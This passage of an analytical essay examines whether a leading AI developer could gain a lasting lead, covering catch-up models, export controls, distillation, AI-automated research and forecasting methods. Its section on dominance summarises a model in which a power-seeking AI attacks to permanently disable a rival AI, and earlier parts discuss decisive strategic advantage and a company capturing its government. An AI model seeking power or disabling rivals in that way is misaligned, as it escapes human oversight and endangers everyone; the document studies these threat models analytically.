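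*Meek Models* therefore argues that being years behind may stop mattering, not that followers will stay within a few months of the frontier. Whether it does depends on how loss relates to useful ability. For example, an ideal observer who accepted a 5 per cent chance of error would need about 13 tokens (words or parts of words) to tell the two models apart at the peak and about 30 after ten years. The models become harder to distinguish on this measure, but 30 tokens is still only a sentence or two.

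The model also assumes that developers keep training on the same kind of data and that all have access to the same improvements in methods. Gundlach and colleagues are unsure whether it applies to AI models that learn from their own generated data or through reinforcement learning, both of which have become more important. Their evidence from real AI models is mixed. Among those in a fixed price range, the best rapidly came closer to the best overall, but when they grouped models by size, the gap seemed to stay constant or widen.

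*Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up from the same research group, narrows the claim. It proves that the gap eventually disappears on any measure with a maximum, such as a test scored out of 100. On a measure without a maximum, the gap disappears only if performance grows more slowly than the logarithm of the logarithm of compute, an extremely slow rate.

One example compares a model's accuracy with the length of task it can complete. In this example, a task consists of independent steps, and the model fails if it gets any step wrong. The table shows a follower that makes ten times as many errors as the leader, first today and then after both have reduced their errors tenfold.

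| | Follower today | Leader today | Follower later | Leader later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Errors per step | 1% | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.01% |
| Success on ten-step tasks | 90.4% | 99.0% | 99.0% | 99.9% |
| Length of task completed half the time | 69 steps | 693 steps | 693 steps | 6,931 steps |

The gap in success on ten-step tasks shrinks from 8.6 percentage points to 0.9, while the gap in task length grows from 624 steps to 6,238. If both developers keep improving at the same pace, the follower's lag stays the same. Customers who need short pieces of code would soon have little reason to pay for the leader's model, while those who want to hand over a month's work would have more reason than before.

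Competition can also keep a small difference in capability valuable. A chess program on a cheap smartphone can now beat the world champion, but it will still lose to a stronger program. Pilz and colleagues give financial trading and lawsuits as similar cases, in which the reward depends on doing better than an opponent.

### Efficiency gains that require scale

The access effect is weaker if better methods mainly help developers that already have a lot of compute. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (Sanderson, Foley and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes innovations that help at any scale from those that help disproportionately at large scale. An earlier statistical analysis, *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), found little sign of the second kind.

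Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tested this with experiments. The 2024 analysis had estimated that methods became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. The researchers removed modern improvements from a small language model one at a time and measured how much more compute it needed. Most of the improvements saved less than half the compute, and together they saved less than 90 per cent.

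They then compared the *transformer*, the design behind almost all current language models, with the older LSTM design at several sizes. The transformer's advantage grew with scale. They estimate that, at 2023 computing budgets, replacing the LSTM with an early transformer cut the computing needed by a factor of 352, and a better balance between model size and training data cut it by a further factor of 3.7. These two changes account for 88 per cent of the total gain they could reconstruct, measured on a logarithmic scale. That total was a factor of 3,360, well short of 22,000.

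For a very small developer, progress may have been much slower than *Meek Models* assumes. *On the Origin* suggests that at 10¹⁶ operations, methods became only about 20 times more efficient over the 11 years, or 1.3-fold a year. If the $1,000 developer in *Meek Models* gained efficiency at that rate instead of 2.8-fold a year, the leader's advantage in loss after ten years would be 0.32 instead of 0.09. This is an extreme case, because $1,000 buys about 10²⁰ operations, and the gains would be larger at that scale.

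The finding matters less for a well-funded follower. Moonshot and Anthropic both use large amounts of compute, and a company with a tenth of the leader's budget can still get most of the benefit of a method that works best at scale. The advantage was also measured against the LSTM, which no leading developer still uses. A transformer with one recent refinement needs about half the compute of an ordinary transformer at every scale.

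These results depend on extrapolation, since the largest transformer in the experiments had 29 million parameters and the LSTM's performance at modern scale is unknown. Still, *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) notes that the gains from better methods could grow with the computing budget, although its main estimates assume that these methods help equally at every scale. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) accepts that progress so far has largely favoured large scales.

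Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) examined how much of the leaders' performance comes from methods that only they have. In *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, they analysed 809 models from October 2022 to March 2025. They estimated how a model's score on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, depended on its training compute, release period and developer. They counted a developer's consistent advantage over others with the same compute as its "secret sauce".

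Compute accounted for 80 to 90 per cent of performance at the frontier. Training compute grew about 5,000-fold between Meta's Llama 2 70B, which scored 30 per cent, and OpenAI's GPT-4.5, which scored 85 per cent. Over the whole period, methods that spread across the industry had the same effect as only a 7.5-fold increase in compute. If this is right, a trailing developer that learned all of the leader's secrets would still be behind unless it also got more chips.

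Methods mattered much more below the frontier than at it. The compute that major developers needed to reach a low score of about 15 per cent fell 50-fold, and their own techniques contributed about as much to this as shared ones. Some developers were up to 61 times as efficient as small developers. But developers' own techniques may include some copying, because the researchers count the use of stronger "teacher" models among them.

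The study's main weakness is its age. It leaves out reasoning models because the researchers couldn't measure how much compute these models use to answer questions. When the researchers added the ten reasoning models they had data for, compute remained the largest factor at the frontier but explained less of the progress. Outsiders also had to estimate the training compute of many proprietary models, although leaving out the least certain estimates produced similar results.

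In *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, Caputo (2025) expected more companies to reach the frontier if enlarging *pretraining*, the initial training on large amounts of text, no longer improved models much. Reasoning models did give trailing developers a new way to catch up, and several used it within months. But reinforcement learning and experiments also use compute, so a change of method doesn't necessarily remove the advantage of having more compute.

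### Secrecy and export controls

Leaders can slow their rivals by publishing less and by keeping staff from leaving. If the improvements that spread across the industry slow down while the leader's private ones continue, the lag grows. Fogelson and colleagues point out that followers would still eventually catch up on measures with a maximum, as long as shared progress doesn't stop completely. Catching up could take much longer than the period a forecast covers.

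Export controls limit followers' compute rather than their knowledge. In 2022, the United States began restricting sales of advanced chips and chip-design tools to China. In the earlier calculation, where effective compute grows ninefold a year, permanently halving a follower's compute adds about four months to its lag. Slowing the growth of its compute adds more to the lag over time. If the follower's compute doubles each year while the leader's triples, the lag grows by about two months every year.

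DeepSeek trained a competitive model, V3, despite export controls on chips. According to Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, the final training run took 2.8 million hours of chip time, which 2,000 chips could provide in about eight weeks. That figure excludes the experiments that came before the final run. V3 doesn't show how close DeepSeek would have been to the frontier with unrestricted access to chips.

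In April 2026, Epoch AI thought the gap between American and Chinese developers was unlikely to narrow much over the next two or three years, because of chip export controls and because China would struggle to expand its own chip production quickly. It was less certain about the longer term. Chinese companies can rent chips abroad or smuggle them in, and domestic production may improve, in which case the controls would only have delayed Chinese developers.

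### Limits on distillation and restricted release

A leader that sells access to its model also gives rivals a chance to distill it. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of doing this with Claude. MiniMax allegedly collected at least 10 million exchanges, which could amount to 100 billion tokens. DeepSeek used only about 4 billion tokens to distill R1 into smaller models. Even if Anthropic had blocked 90 per cent of MiniMax's collection, the remaining 10 billion tokens would have been more than twice that amount. Limits on bulk use would therefore have to block nearly all such collection to prevent distillation, and they would not stop developers from distilling open-weight models.

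The leader could delay distillation by keeping its best model private or offering it only to selected customers, since a follower can't start to distill a model until it has access. If the leader keeps a model private for three months and the follower then needs three months to train on its outputs, the copy appears at least six months after the original was finished. Long delays cost the leader revenue, especially when a rival is about to release something similar.

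One restricted capability still reached an open-weight model within about six months. Anthropic had Claude Mythos Preview by April 2026 but didn't offer it to the general public. In September, Anthropic's security researchers (quoted in Willison, 2026) compared it with Z.ai's open-weight GLM-5.3 on 100 tasks that involved exploiting a flaw to take control of a program. GLM-5.3 fully succeeded in 4 per cent of its attempts and Mythos Preview in 6 per cent. The older GLM-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 never fully succeeded.

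The test covers only one skill, and its success rates are too low to show precisely how far apart the two models were. Z.ai may have developed the capability independently or learned from models that Anthropic did release, such as Claude Fable 5. Either way, restricting Mythos Preview didn't keep the capability exclusive for long.

### When the leader pauses

A leader also loses ground if it pauses training while followers keep working. OpenAI paused some of its training in 2026. Suppose the leader and its closest follower each improve by 2 points a month, and the follower is eight months behind, a gap of 16 points. If the leader stops for three months and the follower doesn't, the gap falls to 10 points, or five months of progress.

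The measured lag takes longer to change. When the three-month pause ends, the follower has reached a level that the leader passed five months before the pause began, so the lag is still eight months. It falls to five months only when the follower passes the level at which the leader stopped, five months after the pause ends. If several other developers are equally close, the field then changes from unipolar to multipolar under a six-month limit. Until then, a forecaster who looked only at the lag would miss the effect of the pause.

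If the follower also pauses for three months, both the gap and the eventual lag return to what they were. If it pauses for only one month, the leader loses two months of its lead. When the leading companies are only a few weeks apart, even a short pause by one can let another overtake it, so each has a reason to insist that the others pause too.

The effect also depends on what the leader pauses. If it stops releasing models but continues to train them, its real lead doesn't shrink, although followers get closer to the public frontier. If it stops one kind of training, it can use the spare compute for experiments and make up some of the lost time later. Followers that rely on distillation may also slow down, because they have no newer model to learn from. A three-month pause could therefore shrink the leader's lead by less than three months.

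## Whether AI that does AI research would lengthen the lead

Leading AI developers now use their own models for much of the work of building the next ones. If better models speed up research, the developer with the best model could improve fastest and pull further ahead, as Yudkowsky expected in 2008. But if the speed-up reaches everyone, followers can close the same gap in less time. Whether the lead grows depends mainly on how much of the speed-up the leader can keep to itself.

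### How a small lead could become a large one

Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) uses national economies to show how feedback widens a gap. Two economies growing exponentially at the same rate keep the same relative size. If growth speeds up as an economy gets larger, the larger one grows faster and the ratio between them increases. Forethought, which studies the effects of advanced AI, models this accelerating growth as *Y*(*t*) = *Y*₀/(1 − *kY*₀*t*), where *Y*₀ is the starting size, *t* is time, and *k* sets how strongly size speeds up growth.

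The same equation can describe two AI developers whose research speeds up as their models improve. Suppose the leader starts with a capability of 2 and the follower with 1, *k* is 0.1, and time is measured in months.

| Month | Leader | Follower | Leader ÷ follower | Follower's lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 5 months |
| 2.5 | 4 | 1.33 | 3 | 5 months |
| 4 | 10 | 1.67 | 6 | 5 months |
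| 4.9 | 100 | 1.96 | 51 | 5 months |

The leader goes from twice as capable as the follower to 51 times as capable, but the follower stays five months behind because it follows the same path. Real developers would hit limits long before their capability became infinite, as the leader's does in month 5 of the example. Still, the example shows that feedback alone widens the gap in capability without lengthening the lead in time.

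A fixed lead in time could be enough for dominance if progress became very fast. In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, Kokotajlo (2019) estimated at least a 30 per cent chance that a single AI project would become able to take over the world, even if progress was gradual. He started from Paul Christiano's slogan that the future would be like the Industrial Revolution but 10 to 100 times faster.

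Kokotajlo argued that at several points in the past 300 years, the strongest country could have defeated the entire world as it was 30 years earlier. The best fleets of 1850, for example, were obsolete by 1860. If progress becomes 10 to 100 times faster, 30 years of it would take 0.3 to 3 years, so a lead of that length should be enough to defeat the rest of the world.

He then had to explain how one project could stay that far ahead without discovering more than the rest of the world combined. In his model, every project can use all public discoveries and its own private ones. The project with the most private discoveries therefore has the most to work with, even if it makes only a small share of all discoveries. Britain had failed to keep its early industrial technology secret, but he thought one company would leak much less than a whole economy. He also expected spying to increase much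 less than the speed of research.

Kokotajlo's examples are countries that were ahead in nearly everything, whereas an AI company might be ahead in one technology and have no army. One of his calculations is also too generous. He compared an imagined lead that narrowed to six months with 15 to 150 years of the Industrial Revolution, but multiplying six months by 10 to 100 gives 5 to 50 years, and 5 years is far short of 30.

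### Leads in ideas and leads in time

Kokotajlo later found a more serious mistake in his own argument. In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (decisive strategic advantage), he wrote that he had confused a lead measured in private ideas with a lead measured in clock time. If everyone innovates ten times faster, a project needs ten times as many private ideas to stay three years ahead.

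He compared two developers that share nothing to identical cars accelerating onto a motorway three seconds apart. The distance between them grows, but they stay three seconds apart. He then supposed that the leader makes only 10 per cent of its discoveries itself and gets the rest from public research. This is like a strong wind pushing both cars, so that the distance between them still grows slightly but the time between them shrinks greatly.

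Suppose a leader has 12 units of progress that it hasn't shared, and the follower advances 12 units a year. The lead is then one year, the time the follower needs to cover the gap.

| What changes | Follower's pace (units a year) | Gap after one year (units) | Lead after one year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 12 | 12 | 1 year |
| Everyone speeds up and shares all new progress | 120 | 12 | 0.1 year |
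| Everyone speeds up, and the leader adds 30 unshared units | 120 | 42 | 0.35 year |
| Only the leader speeds up, from 12 to 24 units a year | 12 | 24 | 2 years |

In the third row, the leader has more than three times its original advantage in ideas but about a third of its original advantage in time. At those rates, its lead in time grows by a quarter of a year each year, so it would need 3.6 years to regain its original lead. In the last row, the lead grows by a year each year.

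To stay a full year ahead after a tenfold speed-up, the leader would need a gap of 120 units by the end of the first year. It would have to add 108 unshared units while the follower advanced 120, so 47 per cent of the leader's progress would have to be unshared. For a six-month lead, the unshared portion would have to be 29 per cent.

These leads measure how long the follower will take to reach the leader's present level, while the lag used for published models measures how long ago the leader was at the follower's present level. The two are equal while progress is steady, but they can differ for a long time after the pace changes. If everyone speeds up tenfold, the lag falls from a year to 0.1 year in about five weeks. If only the leader speeds up, the lag stays at one year for the first year and then grows by six months a year. A forecaster who relied on published scores would therefore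 notice a shared speed-up much sooner than one limited to the leader.

Kokotajlo still believed that a lead of 0.3 to 3 years would probably be enough for a decisive advantage, and that such leads are fairly common. He also guessed that a company doing 30 per cent of the important research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years would probably gain that advantage. The example above can be used to test this guess. If everyone else shares the other 70 per cent, which amounts to 120 units a year, the company adds about 51 private units a year, and its lead grows by about five months a year.

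Whether a lead that grows by five months a year is enough depends on the speed-up. At ten times the old speed, Kokotajlo's rule requires a three-year lead, which would take the company almost seven years to build. At a hundred times the old speed, the rule requires a lead of only 0.3 years, which would take about eight months. His guess is therefore much more plausible for the fastest takeoffs he considered than for the slowest.

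### How much of the speed-up the leader can keep

Private progress has usually leaked through employees, who change companies, talk to friends and sometimes spy. A commenter on the forum version of Forethought's article, *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world*, argues that this leakage would fall sharply once AI systems did the research, because no human would know the important secrets. The commenter also expects a leader with better AI to be harder to hack.

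The argument that AI doing AI research would lengthen the lead applies fully only once people are no longer involved in the research, and no developer has reported reaching that point. Developers who are behind can also train their own models on a leading model's answers without knowing how its developer trained it, and a stolen copy of the model would give them years of private progress at once.

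The lead also depends on who can use the best models, because a developer that sells its best model speeds up its rivals' research. Suppose that two developers each advance 12 units a year, that the leader is one year ahead, and that neither shares new results. The leader's best model then doubles its pace to 24 units a year. If the follower can use the same model, it also advances 24 units a year, and the 12-unit gap becomes a six-month lead. If the follower has only a weaker model that raises its pace to 18, the gap after a year is 18 units, which is still a one-year lead. If the follower has no useful model, it stays at 12 units a year, and the gap after a year is 24 units, or a two-year lead.

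According to *Mythos Begets Fable, Cursor's Composer 2.5, Agents Building Agents*, Anthropic deliberately makes its public model, Claude Fable 5, give worse answers to questions about building cutting-edge AI, but doesn't do this with the otherwise identical Mythos 5. The limit probably makes little difference to OpenAI or Google, which have strong models of their own. It matters more to a developer far enough behind that a rival's model would be its best research assistant.

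Developers with equal access to a model wouldn't get equal help from it, because running thousands of copies of it as researchers takes a lot of computing power. A developer with a tenth of the leader's chips can run about a tenth as many copies. AI would speed up both developers' research equally only if extra copies quickly stopped being useful.

### Christiano's case and the case against it

Christiano expected gradual progress because he thought somewhat weaker AI would greatly affect the world before anyone built very powerful AI. He doubted that one project would pull ahead for a separate reason, that selling technology pays for more research. In reply to Kokotajlo, he argued that a developer that keeps its technology to itself earns less, buys less computing power and falls behind those that sell. He thought selling helps a project grow faster until it is already a large part of the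 world economy. He also thought a project with more computing power than everyone else combined would account for so much of the world's spending that it would look more like a coalition of states than a company.

He made an exception for countries. *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* quotes him agreeing that a major power could pull ahead technologically and eventually win a war easily, and that faster progress would shorten the time this took. Kokotajlo replied that a company could gain control of its government through AI-assisted lobbying and activism, without having to fight it, much as small groups have often gained control of large institutions.

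Kokotajlo also doubted that leaders would need to sell, since investors or a parent company could support them. He noted that DeepMind was losing about a billion dollars a year at the time. Such support would be harder to sustain during a boom. If the rest of the economy doubled every year, investors who could pay for the leading project one year might be too poor to pay for it two years later. A government could keep up better because its tax revenue would grow with the economy.

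Leading developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic sell the use of their models but publish little about how they train them, a combination that neither side emphasised much. Christiano was right that selling would pay for research on a huge scale. But selling a model's answers doesn't reveal the methods behind it the way selling a machine to a rival engineer might, so developers can earn revenue while keeping their methods secret.

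The best-known contrary case is *AI 2027*, a scenario that Kokotajlo and four co-authors published in 2025. In it, a fictional American company called OpenBrain uses its own AI systems to automate its research and keeps the best ones for internal use. Its Chinese rival steals one of its models and remains only months behind, but research has become so fast that those months matter enormously. One of the scenario's authors later estimated that if everything moved 100 times faster, a six-month lead would be equal to about 50 years of military progress.

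*AI 2027* therefore only requires a lead of a few months to last while progress accelerates, not to grow. This is possible if most of the acceleration comes from each company's own models. If most of it comes from shared methods and tools, the lead should shrink to weeks or days.

Forethought reached a more cautious conclusion about countries. It found that trade weakens the argument that the largest economy will outgrow the rest, because countries that trade extensively grow as a single unit. The United States produces about a quarter of world output, so if it stopped trading, a bloc of all other countries would be three times as large and would outgrow it. To outgrow the rest, a country or bloc must start with more than half of world output. Forethought believed the United States could reach that share, because Britain's share of world output rose eightfold in the Industrial Revolution,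 and a similar change would raise the American share to about 70 per cent.

AI developers that share research are like countries that trade. If a leader does a quarter of all research and its rivals pool the rest among themselves, each rival has three times as much research to build on as the leader. They would have to keep their results from the leader, though, and Kokotajlo thought a large group would leak to one company more easily than the company would leak to the group. The rivals also compete with each other, so they may not want to pool anything.

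Forethought found copying the most convincing objection. To prevent it, a leading country would have to stop its companies from selling advanced services and machines abroad, even though these sales would be very profitable. For example, an American AI system might show workers in Germany how to build better robots in their existing factories. Other companies could then study the robots there. Forethought concluded that the leading country could probably outgrow the rest only with a large, well-coordinated effort to prevent copying.

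Forethought considered it plausible but unlikely that a single company would outgrow the world. The company would first need a monopoly on frontier AI. It might get one by automating its research first and then using its lead to buy most of the world's AI chips, lobby for favourable rules or sabotage its rivals. It would then have to acquire more than half of the world's productive machinery and buildings before another company caught up.

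In Forethought's example, the company starts with $1 trillion of physical capital, compared with about $400 trillion in the rest of the world, and has nine months to grow. If its capital doubled every month, it would end with $512 trillion. But Forethought estimated that capital would double only about once a year soon after AI could do all human work, which would leave the company with $1.7 trillion. Forethought adds in a later note that the company would be more likely to overtake the rest of the world than this estimate suggests if AI research had already gone through a period of explosive progress, because its AI could then design machinery that grows much faster.

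### Evidence from 2026

Anthropic has published some of the most detailed figures on AI doing AI research, all of them self-reported. In September 2026 it estimated that Claude "leads" 26 per cent of its AI research and development, up from less than 1 per cent in February. Raj explains in *AI is now building AI* that the estimate uses a scale from Epoch AI that runs from AL0, no AI involvement, to AL5, full autonomy. Claude leads a task (AL4) when it completes most of the work from a general instruction under human supervision. It collaborates (AL3) when it does large parts of a task under close direction, and it did at least that in more than 90 per cent of the work. Anthropic found no area of work at AL5.

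Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Anthropic based these ratings on internal work records, including Slack messages. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* adds that Anthropic acknowledged the lack of a standard method and the risk of using AI to evaluate AI's own work. Anthropic plans to give independent evaluators access similar to that of its employees, according to Ghaffary's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, so outsiders may soon be able to check more of this.

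The 26 per cent is a share of work, so it doesn't measure how much faster research has become. If Claude did that share instantly and everything else took as long as before, the work would take 74 per cent of the original time, a speed-up of only 1.35 times. Claude also helps with most of the remaining work, so the real speed-up could be higher. But people need time to check its output, and The Decoder reports that human code review has already become a bottleneck at Anthropic.

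According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), Anthropic said in its August 2026 Risk Report that AI had made its research significantly faster, but it did not believe the research was moving twice as fast as it would without AI. Yet Claude was writing most of the company's new code.

Other self-reported figures are higher. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, a September 2026 paper led by Tom Cunningham, collects several. Anthropic's engineers estimated in the spring that Claude made them about four times as productive, and the lines of code each engineer added per day rose roughly eightfold between 2024 and mid-2026. In a survey of technical workers more generally, estimates ranged from 1.4 to 2 times. The engineers can be honest in reporting a fourfold gain and the company in estimating less than twofold, since writing code is only part of research and people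 often overestimate how much time a tool saves them.

METR (2026), an outside organisation that tests AI capabilities, found that the case in Anthropic's February risk report didn't adequately support its conclusion. Among other problems, METR criticised the staff survey's sample size and the way it framed questions. It also objected that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before automating it completely. A developer's lead could also grow during that period.

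Public tests avoid some of the problems of self-reporting. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a test in which AI systems rerun published research from the original code and data. The systems succeeded about 20 per cent of the time in 2024 and reached the top of the scale fifteen months later. But Anthropic acknowledges that public tests can't show how much AI is speeding up AI development.

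Cunningham and his co-authors tried to calculate whether the feedback is strong enough for progress to keep accelerating without any more people or computing power. They multiply three quantities, and progress accelerates by itself if the result is more than 1:

- the percentage improvement in AI methods from 1 per cent more research effort, which they estimate at about 1, because methods and research inputs have both roughly tripled each year
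- the proportional increase in research effort when models gain one point on the ECI, which nobody has measured well
- the number of ECI points gained when methods become about 2.7 times as efficient, which they estimate at 6.5

The unknown quantity therefore has to be more than 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 0.15, which means that a model scoring one ECI point higher would have to make research about 15 per cent more productive. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, so reaching the threshold would have required a productivity gain of more than ninefold. Even if engineers' estimate of a fourfold gain is right, that is only about 9 per cent a point (1.09¹⁶ ≈ 4). A twofold gain would be about 4 per cent a point.

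The conclusion is sensitive to the estimate of how fast methods improve. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* also cites an estimate of tenfold a year instead of threefold. If research inputs still triple, the threshold falls to about 7 per cent a point. A fourfold gain would then be enough for self-sustaining acceleration, but a twofold gain would not. The paper concludes that the feedback is probably too weak for now but seems to be getting stronger. For example, OpenAI reported that the share of its research computing power used for internal AI coding grew 100-fold in six months.

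The acceleration could also be temporary, which the paper calls a "growth spurt". For example, if a program already uses half of a chip's potential, AI can at most double the program's speed. The first developer to have a growth spurt could gain a lead that lasts only until rivals make the same improvements.

Self-accelerating progress would not necessarily lengthen the lead. If all developers passed the threshold for it together, their leads in time could stay the same or shrink. A leader could also pull away while the feedback was still below the threshold. Suppose a leader is three months ahead and its research becomes 1.5 times as fast, while its rivals' research doesn't speed up. If all progress came from research, the leader would be six months ahead at its rivals' pace after half a year. The look-back lag, which is how long ago the leader was at its rivals' current level, would take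 a full year to reach six months.

The lead therefore depends on the difference between Anthropic's speed-up and its rivals', but Anthropic's figures cover only its own. At least five companies were within six months of the frontier in December 2026, as one would expect if the speed-up had been small or widely shared. But a private speed-up that began in the summer might not have shown up in published scores by then.

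### From a capability lead to dominance

A developer with a large lead isn't dominant unless it can stop others from catching up. The philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein use the term *polarity problem* for the question of whether one AI system or several would end up in control. They call an outcome "unipolar" if a single AI system shapes the future without any effective rival, which is a stronger condition than a lead of more than six months.

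In their model, the first highly capable AI tries to disable the second permanently, and the second tries to prepare a defence. The attack succeeds if it is ready before the defence. If *A* is the time needed to attack, *D* the time needed to defend and *L* the second AI's lag, the result is unipolar when *A* < *L* + *D*. The time each AI takes to become capable enough to attack or defend has no effect, as long as it is the same for both.

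The attacker has an advantage in this model because the defender starts late. In one example, the lag averages 15 days, an attack takes 30 days and a defence takes 3. With random variation in all three, the chance of a unipolar result is about 0.3 per cent. The result is almost certainly unipolar if the lag is 60 days, an attack takes 6 and a defence still takes 3.

In their model, the effect of a general speed-up depends on whether it also shortens the lag. Suppose an attack takes 90 days, a defence takes 10, and the second AI is 60 days behind. The defence is ready after 70 days, so the attack fails. Now suppose faster AI cuts the attack to 9 days and the defence to 1. If the lag is still 60 days, the defence is ready after 61 days, which is far too late. If the lag also falls tenfold, to 6 days, the defence is ready after 7 days and the attack fails again.

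An AI that could win might still choose not to attack. It might be unsure that it is ahead, or it might lose valuable trade or face retaliation if the attack failed. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein expect a leader to attack in most cases unless failure would be very costly. A defender should prepare even if it thinks its chances are low, because an undefended system could lose everything.

More competitors make dominance harder because the leader would have to defeat all of them, dividing its resources between the attacks, and each competitor would have more reason to defend itself. If the leader had a 92 per cent chance of defeating each of five rivals and the outcomes were independent, its chance of defeating all five would be only 66 per cent (0.92⁵). But the outcomes would be related, because a leader fast enough to beat its closest rival would have even more time to beat those further behind.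 The lag of the second-placed developer therefore matters more than the number of competitors.

The model leaves out much of what would decide a real conflict. It assumes that the AI systems seek power and act independently, and that nobody shuts them down. Governments already have armies and could seize a company's data centres long before its AI had a rival to attack. The estimates of attack and defence times are also largely guesswork. In cybersecurity, attackers tend to have the advantage when both sides spend little, because the defender has to find the same flaw as the attacker. With enough spending, the defender can find and fix nearly all the flaws and may gain the advantage.

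## Combining base rates with arguments about mechanisms

The historical record and the lags measured since 2023 mostly suggest that several AI developers will stay close to the frontier, but research feedback could let one of them pull away. Three common ways to combine these considerations into a single probability are updating a base rate, conditioning on a key question, and pooling separate forecasts. The examples of these methods use invented probabilities. Each is the chance that capabilities will still be distributed on some future date, meaning that at least three companies are within six months of the frontier.

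### Updating, conditioning and pooling

*Updating* means starting from a base rate and adjusting it for evidence about the case itself. Suppose capabilities stayed distributed in 75 per cent of comparable cases, which is odds of 3 to 1. The forecaster then learns that the leading developer's research has sped up sharply. If this news is three times as likely in a field heading for concentration as in one that will stay distributed, the forecaster divides the odds by three. That gives odds of 1 to 1, or a 50 per cent chance that capabilities stay distributed.

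The method works best when a forecaster can judge how likely the evidence would be under each outcome. That judgement matters as much as the base rate. If research would speed up almost as often in fields that stay distributed as in fields that become concentrated, so that the likelihood ratio is 1.2 instead of 3, the forecast falls only to 71 per cent.

A forecaster can easily count the same evidence twice when updating. Engineers' reports that AI makes them more productive and figures on how much code AI writes reflect the same change. A forecaster who starts at 75 per cent and divides the odds by three for each would end up at 25 per cent instead of 50. The base rate may also already reflect the mechanism. Past industries stayed distributed partly because rivals copied each other, so leaks of AI methods justify going above 75 per cent only if AI methods leak more than methods did in those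 industries.

*Conditioning* splits the forecast by the answer to a key question. Suppose strong research feedback has a 30 per cent chance of occurring before the date in question, and capabilities have an 85 per cent chance of staying distributed without it and a 40 per cent chance with it. The forecast is then 0.7 × 0.85 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.715, or 71.5 per cent. If the chance of strong feedback is 60 per cent instead, the forecast falls to 58 per cent.

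Conditioning is most useful when people disagree mainly about one question, because it shows how much the answer changes the forecast. It can also show that they disagree about something else. A forecaster who expects feedback to reach every developer might replace the 40 per cent with 70. The forecast would then be 80.5 per cent, with the chance of strong feedback still at 30 per cent.

The charity evaluator GiveWell (2014) calls this style of reasoning "sequence thinking", which means breaking a decision into key questions, making a best guess on each, and accepting whatever conclusion follows. The conclusion can be badly wrong if the model leaves out an important question, such as whether a government will merge the leading companies. A forecaster can also count feedback twice, because the 85 per cent has to be an estimate for a world without strong feedback. Someone who had already lowered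 it to 75 per cent out of worry about feedback would get 64.5 per cent instead of 71.5.

*Pooling* combines complete forecasts. Suppose an economic historian gives 85 per cent and an AI researcher gives 40 per cent. Their simple average is 62.5 per cent. Another method is to average the logarithms of the odds, which is equivalent to taking the square root of the product of the two odds. The historian's odds are 5.67 to 1 and the researcher's are 0.67 to 1, so the pooled odds are √(5.67 × 0.67) = 1.94 to 1, or about 66 per cent.

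The choice of average matters more when one forecaster is very confident. If the historian had said 99 per cent, the simple average would be 69.5 per cent and the log-odds average would be 89 per cent. Averaging log-odds makes sense if extreme forecasts usually have strong evidence behind them, and the simple average is safer if the extreme forecaster may be overconfident.

Pooling is appropriate when nobody can break the forecasts down into evidence and branches, for example because each relies on long experience. But forecasters often share sources. If a second historian has read the same books as the first and also gives 85 per cent, the simple average rises to 70 per cent without any new information.

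### How the unit changes a base rate

The 75 per cent in the updating example needs a source, and the same data can give very different base rates. Epoch AI's record of the Epoch Capabilities Index from March 2023 to June 2026 contains 18 spells in which one model had the highest score. Only GPT-4's lasted more than six months, and the latest spell was still running. The observed rate is therefore 1 in 18, or about 6 per cent.

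With so few cases, forecasters often use *Laplace's rule*, which adds one imaginary case of each outcome so that they don't treat something as impossible just because it hasn't happened yet. Here the rule gives (1 + 1) ÷ (18 + 2), or 10 per cent. If each of the next eight spells has a 10 per cent chance of lasting over six months, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.9⁸, or 57 per cent.

The median spell since GPT-4 has lasted about seven weeks, so eight ordinary spells take a little over a year. But counting by time rather than by spells gives a much lower chance of a long spell within a year. There was one long spell in about 3.3 years, and if long spells arrive at a constant rate, the chance of at least one in a year is 1 − *e*^(−1/3.3), or about 26 per cent.

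Most of this difference comes from Laplace's rule. Without it, the observed rate of 1 in 18 would give a 37 per cent chance over eight spells. The rest comes from the faster turnover since GPT-4. The whole record averages only about 5.5 spells a year, which would give 27 per cent at the same rate.

The result changes again if the unit is a company's spell in the lead or a single day.

| Unit | Number in the record | Number that qualify | Rate |
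|---|---|---|---|
| One model's spell at the top | 18 | 1 lasted over six months | 6% per spell |
| One company's finished spell at the top | 8 | 3 lasted over six months | 38% per spell |
| One year | about 3.3 | 1 long model spell | 26% a year |
| One day | about 1,190 | about 168 with one company over six months ahead | 14% of days |

Model spells can miss a unipolar field. If a company released a better model every two months and its rivals were eight months behind, none of its models would lead for six months. Company spells can suggest a unipolar field where there is none, because a company can lead for most of a year with a rival only a few weeks behind. The daily count comes closest to the definition of unipolar, but all 168 days come from GPT-4's lead, so they amount to one observation.

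The length of one spell is also related to the length of the next, although the 57 per cent was calculated as if they were independent. A spell ends when somebody releases a better model, so several in a row will be short when companies are releasing models quickly. For example, o3, o3-pro, GPT-5 and GPT-5 Pro led one after another, so OpenAI's release schedule determined when the first three of those spells ended. A new method or a new generation of chips can also help several companies at once.

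For the same average rate, dependence between spells lowers the chance of at least one long spell, because long spells tend to cluster. If all eight spells share one rate and the forecaster is unsure what it is, the assumptions behind Laplace's rule give 51 per cent instead of 57. In the extreme case where the eight spells are either all long or all short, the chance is 10 per cent.

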